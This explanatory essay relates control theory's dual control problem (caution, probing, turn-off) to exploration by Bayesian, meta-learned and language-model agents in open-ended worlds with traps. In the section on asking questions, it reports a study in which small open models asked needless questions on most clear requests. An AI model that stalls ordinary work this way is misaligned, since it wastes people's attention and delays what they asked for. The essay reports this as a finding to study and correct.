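# Dual control and agents in open-ended worlds: where the analogy holds and where it fails

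## Dual control: caution, probing and the turn-off

Dual control is the part of control theory that deals with steering a system while still learning how it responds. Engineers call the system a plant, which might be a motor or a chemical reactor. A controller reads the plant's output, such as a speed or a temperature, and sets its input, such as a voltage or a valve opening. When the designer knows the plant well, the input only has to bring the output to its target. Otherwise, the input must also produce evidence about how the plant behaves. These aims conflict because good control calls for small signals and good estimation calls for large ones. Ritschel (2026), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, calls this the fundamental paradox of adaptive control.

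Any agent that acts in a world it only partly understands, whether a person in a new job or a program on the open internet, faces a conflict between acting well now and learning to act better later. For some plants (the systems being controlled), control theorists can calculate exactly how much weaker an action should be when its effect is uncertain, and when a deliberate disturbance yields enough information to be worthwhile. They also found that caution alone can stop learning. But they derived these results for plants they already knew almost completely, so how far the results apply to open-ended worlds depends on how much they rely on that prior knowledge.

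### Feldbaum's problem

Feldbaum (1960) introduced the name and the problem in Moscow with *Dual control theory. I*, which posed the task of designing a dual controller that is optimal in the statistical sense. *On a class of dual control learning systems* (Feldbaum, 1964) described the method as a mixture of trial actions, which the control device takes to learn about the plant, and directive actions, which bring the plant to the required state. Later writers call the trial actions probing, meaning acting in order to learn even though this makes immediate performance somewhat worse.

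One unknown number is enough to show the whole difficulty. Åström (2018), in *Adaptive Control*, uses this plant:

y(t+1) = y(t) + b·u(t) + e(t+1)

Here y is the distance of the output from its target, u is the input, and e is a random disturbance with mean zero and variance σ². The unknown gain b determines how far, and in which direction, one unit of input moves the output. The controller starts with a normal distribution for b, with mean m (its best estimate) and variance P (its uncertainty). The aim is to minimise the expected sum of y² over some number of periods. If even the sign of b is in doubt, no controller with a fixed response can work, because an input that moves the output towards its target when b is positive moves it away when b is negative.

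Everything useful in the controller's history fits into three numbers, y, m and P. They make up the hyperstate, which means the plant's state together with the controller's beliefs about its unknown parameters. After each period Bayes' rule supplies a new m and a new P, and the rule for the variance, rearranged, is short:

1/P′ = 1/P + u²/σ²

Each period adds u²/σ² to the reciprocal of the variance, which measures how precise the controller's estimate of b is. Doubling the input therefore quadruples the amount added, and an input of zero adds nothing.

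In principle, dynamic programming finds the optimal controller by working backwards from the last period. For each possible hyperstate it computes V, the lowest expected cost still to come. It then steps back one period and picks the input that minimises the expected cost of that period plus the expected value of V afterwards:

V(t; y, m, P) = minimum over u of E[ y′² + V(t+1; y′, m′, P′) ]

Since u changes P′, the benefit of learning enters the sum without any separate bonus for exploring. But the problem soon becomes too large to solve numerically. Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, put the limit at one or at most two unknown parameters. With three state variables, the hyperstate is a probability distribution over a three-dimensional space, and even storing V becomes a major difficulty. Computers are more powerful now, but the computational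 burden still rises steeply with each added unknown and each added period. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, point out that machine-learning researchers now study the same formulation under the name Bayesian reinforcement learning.

Designers therefore look for shortcuts. The oldest is certainty equivalence, which means acting as if the current best estimates were the truth. With b known, the input that cancels the deviation is −y/b, so the certainty-equivalent input is −y/m. For linear plants with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if the inputs cannot alter the variances and covariances of later estimates. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) restates this condition from a theorem of Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse. If the inputs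 can alter those variances or covariances, the control is said to have a dual effect. A plant with an unknown gain fails the condition because P′ depends on the input.

### The cautious law and how it stops learning

Suppose the controller looks just one period ahead. The next deviation is y + bu + e, and its expected square has three parts:

E[y′²] = (y + mu)² + P·u² + σ²

The first part is the deviation that would remain if the estimate were correct. The second is the price of uncertainty about the gain, and it grows with the square of the input. The controller can do nothing about the third. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives m(y + mu) + Pu = 0, and so

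u = −m·y / (m² + P) = −(y/m) × m² / (m² + P)

The cautious law multiplies the certainty-equivalent input by the factor (estimate squared) / (estimate squared + variance). When the variance is negligible, the factor is close to one and the two laws nearly agree. The factor is one half when the estimate equals its standard deviation, and one fifth when the estimate is half its standard deviation. Caution here means acting less strongly because the effect of the action is uncertain.

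The cautious input approaches zero when the variance is large, because the variance is in the denominator, or when the estimate m is small, because the factor shrinks with m² while the certainty-equivalent input grows only with 1/m. Suppose y = 1, σ² = 1, the estimate is 0.1 and its variance is 1. Certainty equivalence gives an input of −10, with an expected cost of 101 for the period, almost all of it from uncertainty about the gain. The cautious input is about −0.1, with an expected cost of 1.99, compared with 2.00 for no input at all. The cautious controller therefore does almost nothing, which is the right choice for a single period.

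The cautious input reveals little about b. It reduces the variance of b only from 1 to 0.99, whereas the input of −10 would reduce it to about 0.01. The controller therefore starts the next period with almost the same uncertainty and, unless the deviation has grown, the same formula prescribes another tiny input. An input of −1 would have halved the variance at an expected loss of 2.81, but a controller that looks only one period ahead gives no weight to that reduction.

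Control theorists call this state the turn-off. The cautious controller acts so weakly that it learns nothing and stays uncertain. Björn Wittenmark devoted a 1971 report to it, *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*, and Klenske and Hennig trace the observation to a 1967 book by Masanao Aoki. The turn-off gets worse if b drifts, because each period then adds variance that the weak input does not remove, and the larger variance weakens the next input further. For this reason Ritschel recommends the cautious controller for plants whose parameters are constant or nearly so, and judges it unsuitable for time-varying plants in general.

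The turn-off need not be permanent. Åström's 1975 survey describes a control signal that stays at zero for long periods. Such a period can end because the input in the formula is proportional to y, so when disturbances push the output away from its target, the input grows again and the controller learns faster. The exception is when the estimate is exactly zero. The cautious input is then zero however far the output is from its target, so no data about b arrive, the estimate stays at zero, and the controller never acts.

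The cautious law is optimal for a single period, and therefore for the last period of any longer problem, when the controller can no longer use what it learns. Probing can appear only with two or more periods. Klenske and Hennig worked through the two-period problem for a simple plant with an uncertain gain, drawing possible gains and disturbances at random because the expected cost has no closed form. As a function of the first input, the expected cost had a minimum on each side of zero but not at zero itself.

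*Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (Åström and Helmersson, 1986) computed the optimal law numerically over longer horizons for the one-unknown plant above. *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 1987) reports that this law stays close to the cautious one when the deviation is large. Even a cautious input is then big enough to be informative. When the estimate is poor and the deviation is moderate, the optimal law acts more strongly than the cautious one. In a simulation where the gain varied tenfold and changed sign midway, the dual controller jumped between caution and probing as the gain passed through zero, and had little difficulty keeping the plant under control.

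Most practical schemes are suboptimal. *Adaptive dual control* (Wittenmark, 2002) explains that they start from the cautious law and add something to keep it from switching off. A designer can add a test signal to the input, set a minimum size for the input, or add a penalty for poor estimates to the cost function.

### Two periods, worked through

How much probing is worth depends on the numbers, and a small example from economics shows both outcomes. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, take a plant that runs for two periods:

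x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·u(k) + c + v(k), for k = 0 and 1

The plant starts at its target, x(0) = 0, but the constant c pushes it away. The controller observes x without error. The parameters a and c are known, but b is not. The cost function is half the sum, over the two periods, of the squared state and r times the squared input, where r sets the penalty for acting.

Their method splits the expected cost of the first input into three terms:

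J = J_D + J_C + J_P

J_D is the deterministic term, the cost if every unknown equalled its best estimate. Write S(1|0) for the uncertainty about the state and the gain just before the controller sees x(1), and S(1|1) for the uncertainty just after. Q(1) is the size of the later disturbance, K and H are weights that the method computes along a planned path, and tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Then

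J_C = ½ tr[K(1)·S(1|0)] + ½ tr[K(2)·Q(1)]

J_P = ½ tr[H(1)·S(1|1)]

The caution term, J_C, covers uncertainty that will affect the system before the controller can respond. It rises with the input here because, when the gain b is poorly known, a larger input makes the result more uncertain. The probing term, J_P, covers the uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes its next decision. It falls as the input grows because a larger input reveals more about b. The weight H(1) is roughly the value of information. The best first input minimises the sum of all three terms.

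Bar-Shalom and Tse compared this method with four others: certainty equivalence, open-loop-optimal feedback, and two adaptive methods by E. C. MacRae and Gregory Chow. Open-loop-optimal feedback allows for uncertainty but plans as if no further measurements would arrive, then replans when one does. Each method chose only the first input, and the second was always the best one given the information from x(1). Bar-Shalom and Tse averaged the cost of each first input over 10,000 simulated runs and searched for the true optimum in the same way.

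In Case I, a = 0.7, c = 3.5 and r = 1. The estimate of b is −0.5 with variance 0.5, and the disturbance has variance 0.2. Case IV is the same except that the estimate of b is zero and r = 0.2.

| Method | Case I: first input | Case I: cost | Case IV: first input | Case IV: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 2.53 | 18.158 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Open-loop-optimal feedback | 1.71 | 17.239 | 0 | 24.10 |
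| MacRae's method | 1.74 | 17.246 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Chow's method | 1.998 | 17.396 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Bar-Shalom and Tse's dual method | 1.33 | 17.350 | 2.40 | 18.70 |
| Optimum, by simulation | 1.63 | 17.230 | 1.67 | 17.60 |

Caution outweighs probing in Case I, where the optimal input is about a third smaller than the 2.53 that certainty equivalence applies. Open-loop-optimal feedback ignores future learning, yet comes within 0.01 of the lowest cost. Ignoring learning does little harm here because an input of 1.63, chosen purely to steer, would still cut the variance of b from 0.5 to about 0.07. Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, calls this accidental learning, as opposed to deliberate learning.

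Case IV removes the accident by setting the best estimate of the gain to zero. The gain is then as likely to be positive as negative, so an input has no effect on average but still incurs a penalty. Four methods therefore apply no input. They learn nothing from the first period, so their estimate is still zero in the second, and they again apply no input. This is the turn-off in its pure form. Certainty equivalence turns off too, because the penalty r limits the huge input it would otherwise prescribe for a tiny gain.

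The optimal controller applies a first input of 1.67 to see which way the plant moves; −1.67 would work equally well. This input adds about 0.98 to the expected cost of the first period, but it reduces the variance of b from 0.5 to about 0.06. The controller can then choose a better second input, which lowers the expected cost by about 7.5.

The difference between 24.10 and 17.60 is a regret, the reward an agent loses (here, the extra cost it incurs) compared with a reference policy, usually the best one. Its size depends on the reference. The four methods have a regret of 6.50 against the best controller that starts without knowing b. Even that controller has some regret against one that knows b from the start, because it must use the first period to learn b.

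In Bar-Shalom and Tse's results, probing dominated caution in Case VII as well as in the fourth case, the only exception they name. In Case VII the state after the first period carries no cost, so experimenting adds little to the total cost, and the optimal first input is 0.85, compared with 0.34 for certainty equivalence. Their dual method includes a term for the value of information, but this case shows that such an approximation can still get that value badly wrong. The method chose a first input of 0.08, and its total cost was 0.681, compared with 0.656 for certainty equivalence and 0.605 for the optimum.

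Two periods is also a very short horizon, and Bar-Shalom and Tse asked for tests over longer ones, where information has more time to make up for the control performance lost in gaining it. How elaborate the probing must be depends on more than the length of the horizon. Klenske and Hennig note that fairly simple exploration can succeed when the same task restarts repeatedly with unchanged dynamics.

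### What the plant has to be like

Five assumptions make Feldbaum's problem solvable in principle, and an open-ended environment is one in which they fail. Such an environment is usually defined as a setting whose possible states, rules and participants nobody can list in advance. That definition mostly concerns the first assumption, that the plant's structure is known and its unknowns are few. Bar-Shalom and Tse's controller has the right equation except for one coefficient, and it assigns some probability in advance to whatever value that coefficient turns out to have. An agent's hypothesis class is the set of possible worlds to which it gives some probability, so in this example the class always includes the true world. Industrial adaptive controllers also need prior knowledge. One convergence theorem that Åström cites requires the designer to know the plant's time delay, upper limits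 on the complexity of its equations and the sign of its leading gain. In an open-ended world, the agent's hypotheses may not include the true rules, which is called misspecification. More data may then give the agent a very precise value for a coefficient in the wrong equation.

The parameters must also stay fixed, or drift by a law that the controller knows. The standard model makes next period's parameters equal to a known matrix times this period's, plus noise with known statistics. Åström conceded in 1975 that this was not very realistic, since the parameters vary randomly but the statistics of that variation are known with certainty. An open-ended world is nonstationary. It changes over time, so what an agent has learned can become false, and it can change in ways that follow no law the agent knows. The value of a probe then depends on information durability, which is how long an observation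 stays useful for prediction. In Case IV, the gain only had to stay the same for one more period for the probe to be useful.

Mistakes in these plants can be corrected. If the first push sends the state the wrong way, the second can bring it back, and the error adds a squared term to the total loss. Dynamic programming can also account for irreversible losses, given the right probabilities, but a controller cannot find out where those losses lie by repeated trial. Open-ended environments contain traps, bad states from which the agent cannot return, and so do some real plants. Åström lists the 1967 crash of the X-15 rocket plane among the disasters of early flight tests in adaptive control.

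The cost function also has to count everything that matters. A quadratic cost counts the deviation and the effort. For a ship's autopilot that can be nearly right, because the drag caused by rudder movements and by the ship's angle to its course is roughly quadratic, though Åström acknowledged in his 1975 survey that engineers often find it hard to set the weights. The cost of 0.98 for the probe in Case IV assumes that the probe disturbs nothing outside the equation. In an open-ended world, an agent can affect things that its designer did not think to include in the cost function. Changes that the function does not count are side effects, so the agent assigns a probe with large side effects the same cost as an otherwise identical harmless one.

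Last, dual control assumes that the plant does not anticipate or resist the controller. The disturbances are independent of the controller's plans, and b keeps its value whether or not it is being measured. Bar-Shalom and Tse published in an economics journal and had economic models in mind, where this assumption is already strained because people may foresee a policy experiment and adjust before it starts. Open-ended environments also include people and other agents who can refuse to take part in a probe or learn from it what the agent intends. The agent may then observe their reaction to the test, which can differ from how they would otherwise have behaved.

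## The case that an open-ended world is a larger dual control problem

The five assumptions describe the plants control theorists chose to study, but Feldbaum's method requires only a set of possible worlds, a probability for each, and Bayes' rule to update those probabilities as evidence arrives. If the set can include worlds with drift, traps and other people, an open-ended environment poses the same problem with far more unknowns. On this view, the theory of caution and probing needs no revision, and the remaining difficulty is computational.

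### One equation over states and beliefs

Machine-learning researchers usually start from the Markov decision process. In this model an agent picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, studied agents that do not know these probabilities. Such an agent has a belief b, which is a probability distribution over the unknown parameters θ. Duff combined state and belief into a hyperstate, as the control theorists had done, and so arrived at the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, gives its Bellman equation, the counterpart of the backward recursion for the plant with one unknown gain:

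V(s, b) = maximum over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) · V(s′, b′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. R is the immediate reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The new belief b′ is the result of applying Bayes' rule to b once the agent has seen action a lead from s to s′. The probability of each next state is an average over the possible worlds, weighted by belief:

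P(s′ | s, b, a) = ∫ b(θ) · P(s′ | s, a, θ) dθ

When there are few states, the belief can be a table of counts, as in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025). Suppose an agent starts with a count of one for "this lever opens the door" and one for "this lever does nothing", so it predicts that the door will open with probability 1/2. If the door opens, the first count rises to two and the prediction rises to 2/3. If it doesn't, the prediction falls to 1/3. The agent can calculate both updates before it pulls the lever, and the value of pulling it includes the better choices that each update would make possible.

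The equation holds because the hyperstate keeps everything in the agent's history that bears on the future, as *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains. But the resulting policy is optimal only relative to the prior, the agent's starting belief. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) notes that the policy's expected performance in the true process cannot exceed that of an agent who knows the process from the outset. The best controller in Bar-Shalom and Tse's two-period example had the same kind of regret.

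### Drift, traps and other agents as hypotheses

Parameter drift requires the smallest change to the dual control problem. Klenske and Hennig hold the parameters constant, but note that including the standard drift law would only add terms to their derivation. If an agent does not know the matrix in that law, it can treat the matrix as another unknown.

Changes that follow no such smooth law require a broader definition of a world. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) defines an environment as any rule that gives probabilities for the next observation and reward from the whole history so far. In one of its examples, the agent earns a reward only by correctly stating whether the current time step is a prime or composite number. The rule stays the same even though the right action keeps changing, so an agent that includes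 this rule among its hypotheses can learn it.

Traps can be modeled as ordinary states. Many proofs about learning agents exclude traps by assuming that every state is reachable from every other, but the Bellman equation does not need that assumption. If an agent assigns some probability to an untried action leading to a trap, the trap's low value reduces the action's expected value, even if the agent has never fallen into a trap.

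Other agents can enter as unknown policies. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent, Mentee, with a mentor, a trusted supervisor whom it can ask what to do. Mentee starts with a probability w(π) for each policy π that the mentor might be following. After a history h, the probabilities are

w(π | h) ∝ w(π) · Π π(a | earlier history)

where the product runs over the steps at which the mentor chose the action a. A policy that predicted the mentor's choices well gains probability, and one that predicted them badly loses it. Because a policy can depend on the whole history, the candidates can include a person who notices a test and behaves differently afterwards.

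Even the cost function can be unknown. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the belief over both rewards and transitions, so an agent can be unsure what its designer wants it to avoid.

### The old controllers as approximate Bayesian learners

If the formulations are the same, the old dual controllers should work as approximate Bayesian learners. Klenske and Hennig rederived in those terms a method that Tse and Bar-Shalom published in 1973. Like the dual method in the two-period example, it plans a path from the best estimates and adds the cost of uncertainty to the cost of that path. The method can calculate the cost of uncertainty in advance because, under its approximations, the variance that remains after a measurement depends on the inputs and not on the measured value. The controller repeats the calculation for many candidate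 values of the current input and applies the one with the lowest total cost. Klenske and Hennig extended the method from linear plants to Gaussian processes and small neural networks, which are more flexible models.

They tested it on a simulated cart on a rail of unknown, varying slope, with 50 runs for each controller. In one experiment, position errors carried a penalty at first, then none for several steps, then one ten times as large as at the start. The dual controller waited until the penalty-free period to experiment. A controller with a fixed bonus for reducing uncertainty experimented throughout, and a certainty-equivalent controller learned only by accident. The dual controller's mean cost was 1.96, compared with 2.64 for the bonus controller, 2.49 for certainty equivalence and 1.75 for a controller that had the true parameters.

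Another experiment added drift to the controller's model. The cart crossed one uneven stretch of rail and then had to stay on a second. After the cart left the first stretch, the dual controller stopped refreshing its knowledge of it, while the bonus controller kept disturbing the cart to refresh knowledge it no longer needed. The mean cost was 1.62 for the dual controller, 1.76 for certainty equivalence and 84.91 for the bonus controller, so nearly all of the dual controller's advantage over the bonus controller came from avoiding useless experiments. Klenske and Hennig say these are very simple systems, but they show an agent choosing what to learn, and when, without a separate reward for curiosity.

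### A Bayesian agent over all computable worlds

Marcus Hutter, the third author of the paper on Mentee, took the idea to its limit with AIXI. This is an idealised agent whose hypothesis class contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. After a history h, it follows the policy π that maximises

Σ w(ν | h) · V(π, ν, h)

The sum runs over all these environments ν. V(π, ν, h) is the discounted reward that π would earn in ν from that point on, and w(ν | h) is the current probability of ν. Hutter's prior gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as the agent observes more. The class includes environments that change over time, contain traps, or have no finite list of states. If the true world is computable, it is in the class, however open-ended it looks to the agent.

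Cohen and colleagues use a much smaller hypothesis class to show how such an agent explores. At each step the agent chooses between action 0, which always yields a reward of 1/2, and action 1, which yields 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 always yielding 0. It assigns probability 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2, …, which makes the probability that action 1 yields 1 from the outset 1/4. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a constant reward of 1/2 has value 0.5.

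Never trying action 1 is therefore worth 0.5. Trying it once, at step 0, is worth

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.5875

Exploring is the better choice. If the trial succeeds, the agent repeats action 1 and earns 1 at every step. If it fails, the agent loses one step's reward and goes back to action 0.

Suppose now that the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. All the later ones together had a prior probability of only 1/204, so the probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103. Even if another trial were sure to succeed in every world where action 1 ever pays, it would be worth at most

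102/103 × (0.9 × 0.5) + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again.

With these numbers, exploration can end much earlier than step 100. A single trial with a chance p of success is worth p + (1 − p) × 0.45, which exceeds 0.5 only if p is above 1/11. After a failed trial at step m, the chance of success at any later step stays below 1/(m + 3). A failure at step 8 or later therefore ends exploration permanently.

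The same calculation can include a trap. Suppose the trial at step 0 has a probability q of ending all reward forever, leaving 3/4 − q for ordinary failure. The value of trying once falls to 0.5875 − 0.45q, which is better than never trying only if q is below about 0.19.

This Bayesian agent and the cautious controller both end up not experimenting, but for different reasons. The cautious controller ignores the benefit of learning, whereas the Bayesian agent has accounted for that benefit at every later step and found it too improbable to justify experimenting. The agent can still be wrong, and if action 1 starts to yield reward at step 200, it misses half of the attainable reward from then on. But after the failure at step 100, the world in which action 1 never yields reward is 102 times as likely as all the others together, and checking again would do worse on average.

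AIXI can stop exploring in the same way, so it is not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent's performance eventually approaches the best still available to it in every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues consider stopping reasonable because they prove that, under an assumption about the true environment, asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. But stopping is correct only relative to the prior, and some priors would keep an agent from exploring at all.

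### Training in place of calculation

The computational burden that held back dual control is just as heavy in open-ended worlds. Duff and Barto call the optimal learning problem intractable in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*. With only two actions and two possible outcomes per step, ten steps allow more than a million sequences. AIXI is even harder to compute, since no program can calculate its choices exactly, however long it runs. If an agent can't use the formulation, there is little value in saying that it covers open-ended worlds.

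One answer is to sample possible futures instead of listing them. *Simultaneous active parameter estimation and control using sampling-based Bayesian reinforcement learning* (Slade, Culbertson and colleagues, 2017) applied Monte Carlo tree search, a sampling method, to simulated objects with unknown physical properties. When the initial estimate of a point's mass was made less certain, the reward from tree search hardly changed, while that from a certainty-equivalent planner fell rapidly. But sampling still requires the designer to supply an explicit model of the possible worlds.

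Meta-learning trains an agent across many tasks so that it learns how to learn. The trainer never has to write out a belief or solve a Bellman equation, because the heavy computation happens during training. The trainer draws a task at random, lets the agent act in it, and adds up all the reward, so the total reflects whatever the agent gives up while finding out how the task works. Training then adjusts the policy, which can use everything the agent has observed in the current task, to raise the average of this total. A policy that reaches the highest possible average is Bayes-optimal, with the distribution of training tasks as its prior. If exploration raises the total reward in some situations but not in others, a well-trained agent should learn to tell them apart.

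The argument is sound, but its guarantee is limited. Real training does not reach the optimum. The training tasks also determine the prior, so an agent trained on a narrow set of tasks may be confident where it should explore.

### Whether language-model agents learn to explore

Language models provide the widest test so far, because developers train them on so many kinds of text and tasks. Early results, from models that developers have long since replaced, were poor. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy et al., 2024) reported that, of all the models and prompts tested on simple slot-machine problems, only GPT-4 with one particular prompt design explored satisfactorily.

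*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) argues that current agents still explore by chance. A language model's weights stay fixed while it works. Sampling more answers, or searching through a tree of them, varies the output without improving any model of the environment. The paper calls an agent curious only if it predicts how the environment will respond, improves those predictions from what it observes, and chooses actions that it expects will improve them further. The agent must also retain the improvement outside its context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once.

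An agent with fixed weights may still be able to learn. A Bayes-optimal policy is itself a fixed function from histories to actions, and as Cohen and colleagues point out, such a function can prescribe quite different behaviour after a long history than after a short one. Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether some of this learning happens through computation within the context. Their condition about retention has more force, because an agent whose early observations have dropped out of its context has lost the beliefs that rested on them, unless it kept notes.

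Training agents to explore changes their behaviour. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applied a meta-learning method called LAMER to two puzzle games and a simulated web shop. In one of the games, Minesweeper, LAMER's agents succeeded within three attempts 74.4% of the time, 19% higher than the best agent from ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains on reward alone. They did slightly worse than the strongest of the ordinary agents on the first attempt but were ahead by the second. Dual control would predict this small early loss followed by a larger gain. But LAMER's agents also behaved in more varied ways, and variety alone makes it more likely that at least one of three attempts succeeds. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used meta-learning to train agents for games against other agents, and they also played well against opponents they had not met in training.

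*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence because it measures exploration separately from success. The researchers put agents into three text-based worlds (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game) with no task and up to 100 steps to explore. They had listed checkpoints for each world, such as places, important objects and ways of using them, and they scored each agent by the share it discovered. A fixed model, Qwen3-4B, then attempted tasks with and without the agent's findings.

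| Explorer | Checkpoints discovered | Change in task success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks only | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks only | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, explored almost everything, and its findings helped the most. In both Qwen models, reinforcement learning on tasks alone reduced exploration. This need not be a fault, since an agent that already knows its surroundings has little reason to explore them. But when Ye and colleagues moved objects, changed the conditions for using them and added distractors in the household world, the agent trained only on tasks succeeded substantially less often. In a separate analysis of its failed runs, 63.4% of actions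 were repeats, and the agent never recovered from an error. This behavior is also hard to defend as rational, because an agent that updates its beliefs would not keep repeating an action that has just failed.

Ye and colleagues alternated task runs with exploration runs during training, with one exploration run for every five task runs and a reward for each checkpoint discovered. This raised Qwen3-4B's average success rate from 73.9% with task-only training to 77.2%, and to 79.5% when the agent could explore before it received the task. Exploring first did not help the agent with task-only training, which scored 73.5%.

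These agents learned to explore, but the training did not teach them what exploration is worth. The checkpoint reward resembles the uncertainty bonus in Klenske and Hennig's cart experiments because it counts every discovery equally, whether or not a later task needs it. Exploring also carried no penalty. Findings from the weaker explorers slightly lowered success, as did findings from the specially trained explorer when it had only ten steps. Qwen3-4B could evidently do worse with incomplete notes than with none, whereas an ideal Bayesian agent never expects to do worse by receiving information that carries no penalty, since it could ignore it.

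### Whether they ask at the right time

Asking a person a question is also a probe. It takes up the person's attention, and the answer has value only if it could change what the agent does. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a benchmark, Ask2Decide, on this idea. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, and it can question an operator who has the missing facts. Each decision is an optimisation problem, so a solver can compute how much worse the plan could be if a fact stays hidden. As controls, the benchmark includes hidden facts that don't affect the best plan, so questions about them are wasted.

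The value of a question also depends on when the answer arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from each of 84 task variants and supplied it at a fixed point during the run, over more than 6,000 runs. They reasoned that its value at time t is at most

(value at the start) × (1 − share of the agent's actions so far that depend on it)

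On one benchmark of tool use, the success rate was the share of tasks in which at least one of three runs succeeded. When the missing information was the task's goal, the rate was 0.40 if the agent never received it, 0.78 if it arrived 10% of the way through, and 0.50 if it arrived at 30%. By 70%, receiving it no longer helped. When the missing information was a data source, the rate was slightly lower if the agent received it at 90% than if it never did (0.25 compared with 0.33), but the groups were small, so differences of that size are uncertain. In software repair, by contrast, learning of a missing constraint at 90% still raised the rate from 0.56 to 0.68.

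Gulati and colleagues then ran three models from late 2025 for 100 sessions each, leaving whether and when to ask up to the model. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, with its first question coming on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the missing information is the goal, most of the value of asking is already gone by the 43% mark.

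Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, found that small open models can time their questions badly even when they correctly represent what is missing, so better estimates alone would not fix the timing. Their agent sees a one-line request and three items, and must either act or ask one question. They chose five model families that ask too much but sometimes act directly. Four of the five asked a needless question on more than 80% of clear requests. In those four, the researchers found that the model's internal activity correctly represented the request as clear, but altering that representation did not change whether the model asked. Altering a different internal signal did, and across the five families it turned 72–100% of the needless questions into correct actions. In the Bellman equation, the choice of action follows from the belief, but in these four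 families the correct belief had no effect on the choice. The sample is small and selected for the fault, but it shows that training can produce an accurate belief without the behaviour that should follow from it.

Designers can instead have the agent make the comparison explicitly while it runs. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent, REVOIR, that samples several possible questions and actions. It asks only if the best question, after subtracting a penalty for asking, is worth more than the best immediate action. In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues tested a similar rule on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility when the penalty for asking was high.

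Both rules apply to one task at a time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that depend on the same person, so a question about one task uses attention that another may need. The agent may therefore do better to keep searching for the answer on its own. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, as each failed trial does in Cohen and colleagues' example, and eventually a question becomes worth the person's time.

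## The case that exploration without recovery is a different problem

In nearly all the examples so far, an agent that probes and gets a bad result can carry on and use what it learned. But a learner who crashes the only helicopter can't use what the crash taught it about the controls. Theorists who study such unrecoverable errors argue that most guarantees in learning theory fail once these errors are possible. If so, a world with traps poses a different problem from a larger plant, because a probe is useful only if it can improve a later decision.

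### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a problem called Heaven or Hell. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which from what it has seen.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of worlds to show the effect on regret. In the first world, action *a* yields a reward of 1 for as long as the agent keeps choosing it, but choosing *b* even once sends the agent to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second world, the effects of the two actions are swapped. Suppose an algorithm chooses *a* first with probability p. It has no evidence yet about which world it is in, so p is the same in both. Over T steps, its expected regret is at least about (1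 − p)T in the first world and pT in the second. These bounds add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more, and every algorithm therefore has regret that grows in proportion to time in at least one of the worlds.

The agent in Heaven or Hell knows as little at the start as the controller in Bar-Shalom and Tse's Case IV, which did not know the sign of the gain. That controller could use the result of its first input to choose a better second one. The agent also learns which action was right as soon as it tries one, but it can no longer use the answer.

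Learning theorists usually avoid the problem by assumption. Some assume that the agent returns to its starting state after each episode, and others that every state is reachable from every other, which they call ergodicity. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, informally describe an ergodic environment as one in which "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They object that authors present the assumption as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in practice. Another option is to compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that, by this standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

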